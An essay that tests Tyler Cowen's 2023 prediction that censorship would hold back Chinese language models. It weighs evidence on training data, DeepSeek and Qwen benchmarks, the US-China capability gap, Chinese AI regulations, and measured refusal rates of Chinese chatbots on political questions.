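# Tyler Cowen's 2023 prediction that censorship would hold back Chinese language models

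## What Cowen argued in 2023

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University who has written the blog Marginal Revolution for about two decades and was also a regular Bloomberg columnist in 2023. Early that year, within months of ChatGPT's launch, he argued that political censorship would put China at a disadvantage in building similar systems. No open copy of his Bloomberg column on the subject has turned up, so this account is based on four blog posts he published between January and March.

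A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and do tasks. Developers start with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns from this text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to say. In one common form, people tell the model which of its answers are right and which are wrong. The Wire China explained in March 2023 that a developer can therefore censor at the input, by withholding text or pictures, or at the output. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave the magazine an example of censorship at the input. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, left nudity out of its training data, so the program had basically no concept of it. Users then took the open-source code and trained the program on some nudes,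 and it could depict nudity without trouble.

The Great Firewall is China's system for blocking and filtering foreign internet services at the network level. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the censorship that platforms such as WeChat impose on their own users. People in China get around the firewall with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route their traffic through a server abroad.

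### Earlier views on AI and autocracy

Cowen already doubted in 2022 that AI helps dictators. In *Maybe AI Isn’t as Scary as We Thought*, a Bloomberg column published that July, he argued that programs like DALL-E, which draws pictures from a written description, and GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, did more for individuals and small firms than for states. Autocracies, he reasoned, could already hire all the copywriters they needed. He also argued that China's surveillance technology had turned from an asset into a liability, because it had made possible a Zero Covid policy that the country was now stuck with at great expense. More generally, he described autocracy as a "high variance" form of government that produces big successes and big failures because it has few checks and balances, and he argued that advanced AI raises the stakes. This reasoning does not involve censorship, and it allows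 for success as well as failure, since a high-variance state might build a very good language model as easily as a very bad one.

Schneider interviewed Cowen for *ChinaTalk*, a podcast and newsletter about China, on December 13, 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and released the interview on January 10 (Schneider 2023). Asked about China and AI, Cowen said "serious people" had told him that China was ahead in surveillance and in managing drone swarms, and that the United States was ahead in virtually everything else. He stopped short of endorsing this view. He himself named immigration as a weakness, because China does not attract the best people from abroad. He did not say that censorship would hold back language models. He also said that AI was spreading, and people were copying it, much faster than he would have thought even a year before, and that China was among the hardest countries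 to predict. Both remarks are in some tension with the prediction he would soon make.

### A censored stock makes a worse model

Cowen linked censorship to the quality of Chinese LLMs in January 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Will Chinese LLMs be much worse?* He used economists' distinction between a stock, the amount of something that exists at a given moment, and a flow, the amount that arrives over a period. He argued that censors could once leave the stock, all the books and journals already in print, mostly neglected in libraries and regulate just the flow of news. That no longer works with an LLM, because whatever the model writes is a new flow derived statistically from the stock.

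A state that wants safe answers then has to review the text used to train its models. Cowen argued that even if censors could keep out the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which the army crushed, they would still have to decide what to do about the rest of Chinese history and Japanese accounts of the war with Japan. They would also have to decide whether to allow English-language economics blogs, the journal archive JSTOR, and discussions of John Stuart Mill on free speech. He asked how good the remaining text would be.

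Cowen's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that removing censored text weakens a model's general ability as well as its knowledge of politics, so that a model trained without Mill's writing also reasons worse about contracts or physics. The second is that Chinese developers remove a large amount of text before pretraining. A model that was trained on heavily censored text and still matched Western models at mathematics and programming would refute the first assumption. If developers removed little text, Cowen's reasoning could still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to their models.

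Some evidence on that last point came within weeks. On March 3, Scott and Iyengar (2023) reported in *What the ChatGPT Moment Means for U.S.-China Tech Competition* that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had trained its forthcoming chatbot Ernie on English-language material from Wikipedia and Reddit. China blocks both sites, so a Chinese company could evidently train on text that Chinese citizens were not allowed to read.

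*China's ChatGPT Fever* (Zhang, 2023) translated a much-discussed piece by Xiao Fang, a reporter at the Chinese business outlet Jiemian, who blamed poor Chinese training text on commerce. Xiao argued that Chinese platforms wall off their content to keep traffic, charge for access even to contracts and other documents, and judge writing by whether it kills time and brings in revenue. Xiao cited a Peking University professor's figures showing that in 2021 English accounted for 60.4% of the content of the world's top ten million websites and Chinese for 1.4%, although the two languages had comparable numbers of users. Censorship may have contributed to that imbalance, but Xiao's account does not depend on it, and a weak Chinese model in 2023 would have been consistent with either explanation.

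Schneider, annotating the translation, suspected that the quality of writing in a language would not decide how good its models were. A remark by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, quoted in the same newsletter, supports him. Leike had written that the company's models learned to follow instructions in other languages even though it had trained them to do so almost exclusively in English, and that nobody there knew why. If ability transfers between languages in this way, a limited body of Chinese writing is less of a handicap than it seems.

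### Outputs are too varied to police

The argument that nobody can control what an LLM says came from a reader who signs himself dan1111, whose comment Cowen reprinted, also in January, in the Marginal Revolution post *On censorship of LLM models, from the comments*. Dan1111 pointed out that a search engine can only return pages it has crawled, so a censor can be fairly confident of having removed a topic. An LLM has no such list of possible outputs, and what it produces can surprise even its makers. Withholding training text does not solve the problem, because the model may assemble an offensive answer from pieces that are harmless on their own. Nor does adding a filter, to judge by how often users had already found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions. Chinese censors can also ban a topic overnight after a controversy, and it is hard to reproduce that change in a model that has finished its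 training.

Cowen endorsed this conditionally, writing that "to the extent that is true," the West was sitting on a huge propaganda victory. In February he added his own version of the argument in a Marginal Revolution post, *LLMs and censorship*. He suggested that Baidu could perhaps remove the Tiananmen references, but that users would then try jailbreaking (using prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) or simply ask a Western model.

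Together, the comment and the argument about training text present China with a dilemma. It can remove much of the training text and damage the model, or keep the text and lose control of the answers. China could avoid this by training on nearly everything and then censoring the answers well enough, which is a lower standard than the one dan1111 set. He did not consider having the model refuse anything close to a forbidden subject, a crude remedy that would inconvenience few users if most want help with code or homework. If Chinese chatbots reliably withheld forbidden answers from ordinary users and adopted new taboos within days, that would be evidence against his view, even if a determined tinkerer could still get past the censorship.

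### Users will leave, and the Great Firewall will give way

Cowen's boldest claim was that the Great Firewall would collapse. In the February post he wrote that the practical reason for using a VPN "just shot way up," since Western LLMs were now on the other side of the Firewall. People who used them for practical help would also get more and more of their information and worldview from them. On March 21 (the date is in Language Log's *ChatGPT-4*, which quoted him) he went further in Marginal Revolution's *Yes, the Chinese Great Firewall will be collapsing*. He was responding to an interview with Fang Binxing, the computer scientist and former official whom many regard as the Firewall's chief designer. Fang had warned that GPT-4 could shut people in an "information cocoon" by answering everything they ask. Cowen thought Fang had understood the point. LLMs were so useful that Chinese users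 would seek out the best ones, and China would not be the one censoring those. Before long, he added, a good model might need only a single graphics processor (GPU) to train and might fit on a phone, where the Firewall could not block it. Reason's *Maybe A.I. Will Be a Threat—To Governments* picked up the post soon after.

The headline is unqualified, but Cowen hedged in the February post because he was unsure how much access Chinese citizens had to Western models. He wrote, with a question mark, that he believed it was currently unfettered. Their access was in fact restricted, since OpenAI offered no service in mainland China and mainland students, as Zhang noted, lacked the easy VPN access of their peers in Hong Kong. On February 22, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, regulators told Alibaba and Tencent that they could not offer access to ChatGPT.

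This part of the argument also assumes that Chinese models are worse. People will bother with a VPN if the models available at home are clearly inferior. If a domestic chatbot were about as good, most of the pressure on the Firewall would disappear, so the March post would be refuted if the Firewall survived and most Chinese users were content behind it. Models small enough to download and run at home complicate the argument, since they can cross the border in either direction. Cowen partly anticipated this. "Oddly," he added in an aside, some Westerners might look for the Chinese LLM too. He may have been thinking of a remark from February, that readers on the right who were annoyed with ChatGPT's refusals might find Baidu's model "more than willing."

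### China ends up with inferior models

In the four posts, Cowen raises the possibility that Chinese models will be worse but never flatly states that they will be. In January he asked whether China would end up with "a much worse set of LLMs" or whether they would "in essence anglicize most of what they learn and in time know." A model that anglicizes takes its knowledge from English text, so the limits of the censored Chinese library would no longer matter much. In February, with Baidu's model due the following month, he wondered how good it would be at launch and in a year. He suspected it would have to learn from Western texts and audio to be competitive.

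With these hedges, Cowen's prediction allows two outcomes. Either Chinese developers keep Western text out and get a poor model, or they let it in and get a good one that carries Western habits of thought to Chinese users. In the second case, Cowen expected those habits to make "new inroads upon Chinese minds" even if every mention of Tiananmen was removed. He returned to this idea in Marginal Revolution's *Will American soft power triumph through AI?* (2025), where he described all the leading models as having Western "souls." Because both outcomes favor the West, the soft-power half of the argument is hard to test. A strong Chinese model would refute the forecast of inferiority but be consistent with the "anglicize" claim. A strong model trained on plenty of Western text that still gave Chinese users the Party's account of the world would count against both halves.

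On quality alone, the test is how well Chinese models perform at ordinary reasoning, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A chatbot that does not answer questions about 1989 but writes software as well as its American rivals would count against Cowen, because his worry was about the whole model. A lasting gap would not prove him right, since shortages of chips or researchers could also produce one. He also gave no date or measure for his prediction. In *AI is improving faster than most humans realize*, a Bloomberg column from the same January that does not discuss China, Cowen (2023) wrote that LLMs improve in leaps and that he had no prediction for the rate. If LLMs do improve in leaps, the ranking of Chinese and American models in any one month of 2023 was weak evidence about where they would stand later.

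### Others who held the view

Many people thought the same that year, and most of them hedged less. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship made Chinese models unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT." His prediction is easier to check than anything Cowen wrote because it names a model to compare against. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recalled the forecast after DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, had contradicted it. By September, the linguistics blog Language Log was calling China's chatbots "certain to be inferior" in *Chatbot censorship in China* (2023).

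Foreign Policy's *China’s Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* (March 3, 2023) gave a different reason. The article, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also posted, argued that the Party ranks control of information above innovation. Xi Jinping would therefore have to choose between staying competitive and avoiding short-term unrest, and his choice might slow both the development and the release of chatbots. On that account, China could have good training text and still fall "a pace behind." This is a claim about political will, and a government can change how much risk it accepts far more quickly than a developer can replace missing training text.

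Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia who teaches at Yale, came closest to Cowen's reasoning about text. China had long assumed that abundant data and weak privacy protection gave it a structural advantage in AI. Roach (2023) argued in May that LLMs had reversed this advantage, since they benefit from the free flow of ideas. By erasing references to the Cultural Revolution, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and much else, he wrote, the censors had narrowed and distorted the information from which models would learn. He also argued, as Cowen had not, that draft rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would force the agency to track down forbidden answers one by one, and that the harder it tried, the less Chinese chatbots would produce.

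In *Stephen Roach thinks China is poorly positioned to capitalise on recent advances*, a reprint of the column, Roach conceded that nobody could measure the effect precisely and offered a proxy. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political liberties, had given China 2 points out of 35 for limits on online content in 2022, against an average of 20 for the countries it surveyed. That score describes what people in China can look up, so it is poor evidence of what Baidu's engineers could train a model on. The report about Wikipedia and Reddit had already suggested that the two were very different. Roach also cited a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that ChatGPT produced far more falsehoods in Chinese than in English. Because ChatGPT is an American model, the finding may be evidence about the Chinese text available to everyone, but it does not show that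 Chinese developers were worse off than OpenAI. Roach's column omits Cowen's question about anglicizing, which would have exposed the difficulty.

A few writers disagreed. The Georgetown Security Studies Review said the clampdown on ChatGPT would "not necessarily" set China back, and expected the big technology companies to build their own versions under Party oversight. The South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown* argued that China's serious problems lay outside censorship: its chip industry was behind, American export controls had reduced its supply of foreign hardware, and most of its best researchers were leaving for the United States.

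## How Chinese models performed and spread

### 2023: a suspended chatbot and a late one

Through the first half of 2023, events seemed to support Cowen's prediction. ChatYuan, the first Chinese chatbot in the style of ChatGPT, launched on February 3. Six days later its Hangzhou developer suspended it, citing violations of existing regulations. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* (2023) collected answers that users had shared. ChatYuan already had a list of forbidden terms, and a question about Xi Jinping produced only an error message. But it also produced an analysis of the economy that listed a property bubble, weak exports and pressure on jobs, and concluded that the outlook was not optimistic. Many users assumed that this answer led to the suspension, but the company later changed its notice to "system maintenance," so the cause remains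 uncertain. If the users were right, the case supports dan1111's point about unpredictable outputs, because a word list can block a leader's name but not a pessimistic analysis written in ordinary words.

Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March. Robin Li, the chief executive, showed recordings of the model instead of demonstrating it live. He admitted on stage that it was "not perfect" and said Baidu was releasing it because of market demand. According to ChinaFile, when testers later asked about Tiananmen or Xinjiang, Ernie refused to answer, suggested another subject or restarted the chat window. Censorship plainly caused these refusals, but it does not obviously explain the cautious demonstration, since Baidu had taken less than four months to respond to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had worked toward for years.

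In *China notes, July ’23*, the technology analyst Dan Wang (2023) observed that Chinese companies had models that often scored well on benchmarks but had released them only in controlled settings. He thought a lack of advanced chips and Chinese training text probably hurt them, but he reasoned that a stronger force had to be holding them back, because Chinese companies rarely hesitate to sell a substandard product to be early. He suspected that the leadership saw chatbots, like social media, as having little economic benefit and a lot of political risk. As a minimum test, he proposed that if Chinese consumers still mostly lacked access to domestic alternatives to ChatGPT at the end of 2023, it would be time to revise the popular idea that America invents AI and China is better at applying it.

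After regulators gave permission, Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public on August 31, and several rivals opened theirs at about the same time. China therefore passed the test four months before the deadline. Training text had not become less censored over the summer, which suggests that the political caution Foreign Policy had described held Chinese models back in 2023 more than the shortage of training material Cowen had pointed to.

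### DeepSeek and Qwen catch up with recent American models

DeepSeek, backed by a Chinese hedge fund, started work that same summer and published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* in December 2024. It trained the V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them English or Chinese. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which keeps training and running costs down. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so a competitor starting from nothing would have had to spend more.

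*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) followed in January. R1 starts from V3's pretrained model and adds training in reasoning step by step before answering. According to a revised version of the paper, this extra training cost $294,000, on top of the cost of V3. The table compares both models with the American ones DeepSeek chose: GPT-4o (May 2024 version), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024).

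| Test (percent correct) | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
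| Short factual questions in English (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese (C-SimpleQA) | 64.8 | 59.3 | 51.3 | 63.7 | – |

V3 was far ahead in mathematics and behind Claude at repairing software, and R1 was close to o1 on everything except English facts. The two rows on factual questions bear directly on Cowen's argument. If censorship had reduced what the models knew, the damage should have been worst in Chinese, the language the censors control. Instead, V3 beat both American models on Chinese facts and lost to them on English ones. DeepSeek attributed this to devoting more of the training to Chinese knowledge.

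DeepSeek ran most of these tests itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. On Chatbot Arena, a more independent check, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On January 24, 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in rankings adjusted for length and formatting.

The e-commerce company Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its largest version scored 81.5% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1 and 86.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On PhD-level science questions, it scored 71.1%, compared with 78.0% for o1 and 84.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison leaves out o3, which OpenAI had released two weeks before Qwen3. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, o3 scores about 147 and Qwen3 about 139.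 Chinese developers had matched the American models of a few months earlier, but American companies had since released stronger ones.

### How developers got around the shortage of text

Cowen had asked whether Chinese models would "anglicize" what they learned, and to a large extent they did. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on English and Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen team used 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, twice as much text as for the previous Qwen. The team also labeled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety to help filter them. It may have removed political material in the process, but it still had an enormous amount of text left.

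The Qwen team used its own models to produce some of the training data. One model read the text out of PDF-like documents and another cleaned it up, which yielded trillions of tokens. Older Qwen models then wrote trillions more as textbooks, questions with answers, and computer code. This model-written text, called synthetic data, is better suited to practice in mathematics and programming than to filling gaps in history, since a model cannot supply facts it never learned.

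Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving rewards, does even more to weaken Cowen's argument, because it does not need human-written answers. To train an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave V3's pretrained model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the code on test cases, and gave the attempt a reward *r*. The training method then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

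A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%.

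Reinforcement learning on problems such as equations avoids the problem Cowen described, because censors have no reason to object to the solutions. But models still need to learn from text. DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models already have much of the potential that reinforcement learning brings out, and a model pretrained on heavily censored text might have had less of it.

The last method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Chinese companies openly distill their own models. When DeepSeek trained its older V2.5 model on answers from an early version of R1, V2.5's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, although its answers became about twice as long. DeepSeek also improved small models from Alibaba and from Meta, the American company that makes Llama, by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of which were reasoning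 written by DeepSeek's own models. The Qwen team found that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for small models and took less computing.

Whether Chinese companies also distill American models is in dispute. DeepSeek acknowledges in the R1 paper that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It denies adding such answers on purpose during pretraining. The V3 report lists DeepSeek's own models and human annotators as the sources of its post-training data.

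American officials allege much more copying. A House committee accused DeepSeek of stealing from American models, and in September 2026 *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. The analysts in that article thought copying was not the only explanation for China's progress. The accusations also don't establish how much of the models' ability came from copying. If much of it did, Chinese models owe part of their strength to companies that train without Chinese censorship, and their scores are weaker evidence of what China could build from its own text.

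### The gap in 2026

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In the spring of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government evaluator, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI (2026) judged it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek itself had reported results level with those of American models that were only two months old.

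The choice of tests accounts for the difference. In three mathematics contests, V4 scored 96% or 97%, and the leading American model, GPT-5.5, scored between 96% and 100%. CAISI also used two tests that were not public, so developers were unlikely to have trained on the questions. On the first, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the second, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so it is not neutral in a contest with China. But it chose its tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure that it was running the model properly.

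Other estimates make the gap look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the top Chinese models had almost caught up with the top American ones, and Business Today (2026) cited the report's figure of a 2.7% American lead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are compatible with a lag of several months, because once the best models all score above 90% on a test, a model most of a year behind may trail by only a few points. A lag in months is the more useful measure for Cowen's prediction because it does not shrink when a test becomes too easy.

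The lag may have narrowed in the summer. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it ranked third on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. A Mozilla report gave the same figure for Chinese open-weight models specifically, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation could stretch the lag to as much as nine months.

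### Chips, money and the habit of following

A lag of four to eight months could have many causes. The main alternative explanation to censorship is a shortage of chips, since American export rules restrict Chinese companies' access to the most advanced ones. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, cited in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, said American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese companies take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance.

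Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 14 times as much computation to train as the Qwen3 version Alibaba had released in July, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index and the Qwen model about 145. That gap is small given the difference in computation, so censorship can explain little of it.

Mistral, a French company that trains its models without Chinese censorship, has also trailed the American frontier. Its Medium 3 model, from May 2025, scores about 135 on Epoch's index, slightly below Alibaba's Qwen3 from the month before, though the margins of error overlap. Mistral is only one company and has far less money than Alibaba, but its record shows that a developer can fall behind the United States for reasons unrelated to political censorship.

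Chinese developers have worked under censorship the whole time, yet their lag has varied between four and 14 months, so something else must account for most of the variation. Censorship could still be adding a steady month or two to the average lag. One would not expect a lack of history and political philosophy in the training text to make V4 weak at hacking challenges and abstract puzzles, unless such reading improves reasoning in general, as Cowen's argument requires. Wang had offered a simpler explanation for a lag in almost any technology: Chinese companies were repeating steps that Western companies had already taken. A company that copies a method after someone else has shown that it works will be late even if it has all the chips and books it wants.

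### Who uses the models

Censorship has done little to deter foreign users. Microsoft, Google and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 on their cloud services soon after its release. ChinaFile reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the Beijing company Z.AI were consistently among the ten most used developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, in the second half of 2025. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones but were contributing to a rapid rise in global use of Chinese AI.

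Price is part of the attraction. V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that companies mostly want a model to answer questions such as "where is my order?", which do not involve Taiwan or Tiananmen. Cowen had suggested in passing that some Westerners might look for the Chinese LLM. Many have done so, though largely because Chinese models are cheap and can be modified.

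Most of the buyers who avoid Chinese models are governments. Several American federal agencies and states have barred their employees from using DeepSeek on official devices, as have Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan. Germany has asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. These governments are mainly concerned about national security and the storage of users' data in China. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids the second problem because it sends no data to DeepSeek.

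The Great Firewall has not collapsed. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so they relied on OpenAI's published scores. The R1 paper also includes the rules that DeepSeek's chatbot service uses to review risky conversations. One rule forbids answers that teach people to bypass network restrictions, so the chatbot helps in a small way to maintain the Firewall.

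It is harder to tell how many Chinese people use Western models anyway, since those who connect through a VPN have good reason not to say so. But the incentive Cowen was counting on has certainly weakened. Since 2025 anyone in China has been able to use a domestic model several months behind the best American one, a gap that matters little for homework or office work.

Cowen was more accurate about small models that the Firewall could not stop. The smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion parameters and can run on a phone. But Chinese companies now train and supply such models themselves. Small Western models have also entered China, and DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama on reasoning produced by R1 and released the result worldwide.

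## How censorship is built into the models, and what it costs

### The rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and the final Interim Measures in July. The measures took effect on August 15, two weeks before Ernie Bot opened to the public. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before launching a chatbot that could sway public opinion, a company must file its algorithm with the CAC and complete a security assessment. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes the measures as an extension of China's older censorship system, in which companies police their own platforms and the CAC can fine them or shut them down.

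The final measures exempt research, and services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore build an uncensored model in its laboratory without breaking these rules. But if it later wants to offer the model to the Chinese public, it is responsible for the text it trained the model on.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set numerical requirements in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document known as TC260-003. Baidu, Alibaba and other developers helped draft it. It lists 31 risks, many of them unrelated to politics, such as age discrimination and the theft of trade secrets.

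A developer must sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy." Once the text is collected, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces, and at least 96% of them must be free of the listed risks. The developer then uses software to help check at least a tenth of the collection, and at least 98% of that sample must be free of them. The document also tells developers to filter out all such material, but a collection the size of V3's 14.8 trillion tokens could pass the 98% test with almost 300 billion tokens of it, if the forbidden pieces were of average length.

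One much stricter clause, the closest to what Cowen had in mind, bans training on information that China blocks. Read literally, it would rule out the Wikipedia and Reddit text that Baidu had reportedly used for Ernie. But the document also tells developers to draw on several sources in each language, including English, and to match foreign text "reasonably" with domestic text. A national standard based on TC260-003 took effect in November 2025, and DeepSeek was among the companies that helped draft it. The standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), keeps the percentages but omits the ban on blocked information from its chapter on training data.

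The rules on refusals bar a model from refusing too many questions as well as too few. A developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second, which must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

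A developer can't comply by having the model refuse everything that sounds political, because the model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions but no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. Suppose a model refuses 290 forbidden questions and 24 permitted ones. It fails because it refuses too many permitted questions. The developer retrains it to be less cautious, and it now refuses only 12 permitted questions. If it also answers six more of the forbidden ones, it refuses only 284 of those and fails by one question.

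Developers write their own questions, so they partly decide how hard the test is, but the authorities seem to expect more than the minimum. *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* (Staunstrup, 2026) cites reporting from July 2024 that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should refuse. About half concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

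TC260-003 also calls for a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which developers should update at least once a week. They can add new keywords without retraining the model, which largely answers dan1111's point about topics that the censors ban overnight.

### Where censorship can act

A developer can censor a model's answers by removing text before pretraining, teaching the model during post-training what to refuse, or adding a service-level filter, which is separate software that blocks questions or deletes answers.

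Cowen's main argument was about text that a model is never trained on, so only the removal of text before pretraining bears directly on it. Post-training a model to avoid certain questions can do damage, for instance by making it refuse harmless ones, but it leaves most of what the model knows in place, including what it learned from Mill. A filter on prompts or answers does not change the model, so it cannot make the model worse at subjects such as physics.

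There is some evidence that regulators influence even the training text. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign against the abuse of AI. The CAC reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages. The account does not include how much text Baichuan gave up.

Censorship also affects pretraining indirectly. Decades of deletions have left little Chinese writing online about protests, so a developer who collects Chinese web pages gets a censored collection without removing anything. American developers have the same problem. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers closer to Beijing's position when researchers questioned them in Chinese instead of English. Chinese companies may rely more on Chinese text, but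 gaps in the Chinese web affect both, so they can explain only part of any difference between the two countries' models.

### What Chinese chatbots withhold

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

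The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some were false. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Post-training could cause such an error, but models also often make up facts about people who rarely appear in their training text. Baichuan and ChatGLM each had an inaccuracy rate of 8%, similar to the foreign models, so the problem was not common to all Chinese models.

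To test whether Chinese training text caused the refusals, Pan and Xu compared each model's refusals in Chinese and English. The models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be odd if the Chinese models were just worse or their developers lacked money and chips. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was the only one in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect. Its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the regulations caused the refusals.

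The language pattern does not hold for every model. Willison (2024) relayed tests in which Alibaba's Qwen 2 refused the same questions over 80% less often in Chinese than in English, although some of the Chinese answers were nationalist propaganda.

Pan and Xu sent their questions to the models through programming interfaces, which can bypass the filters in a consumer chatbot. Ablove and colleagues studied those filters. In March 2025 they typed 80 sensitive questions into five Chinese chatbots in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and recorded the data passing between the chatbot and the browser. The table shows how many questions a filter blocked at least once.

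| Chatbot | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

Doubao's low total does not mean it answers freely, because the researchers counted only blocking by outside software. The table would not include cases where a model had itself learned to avoid a subject.

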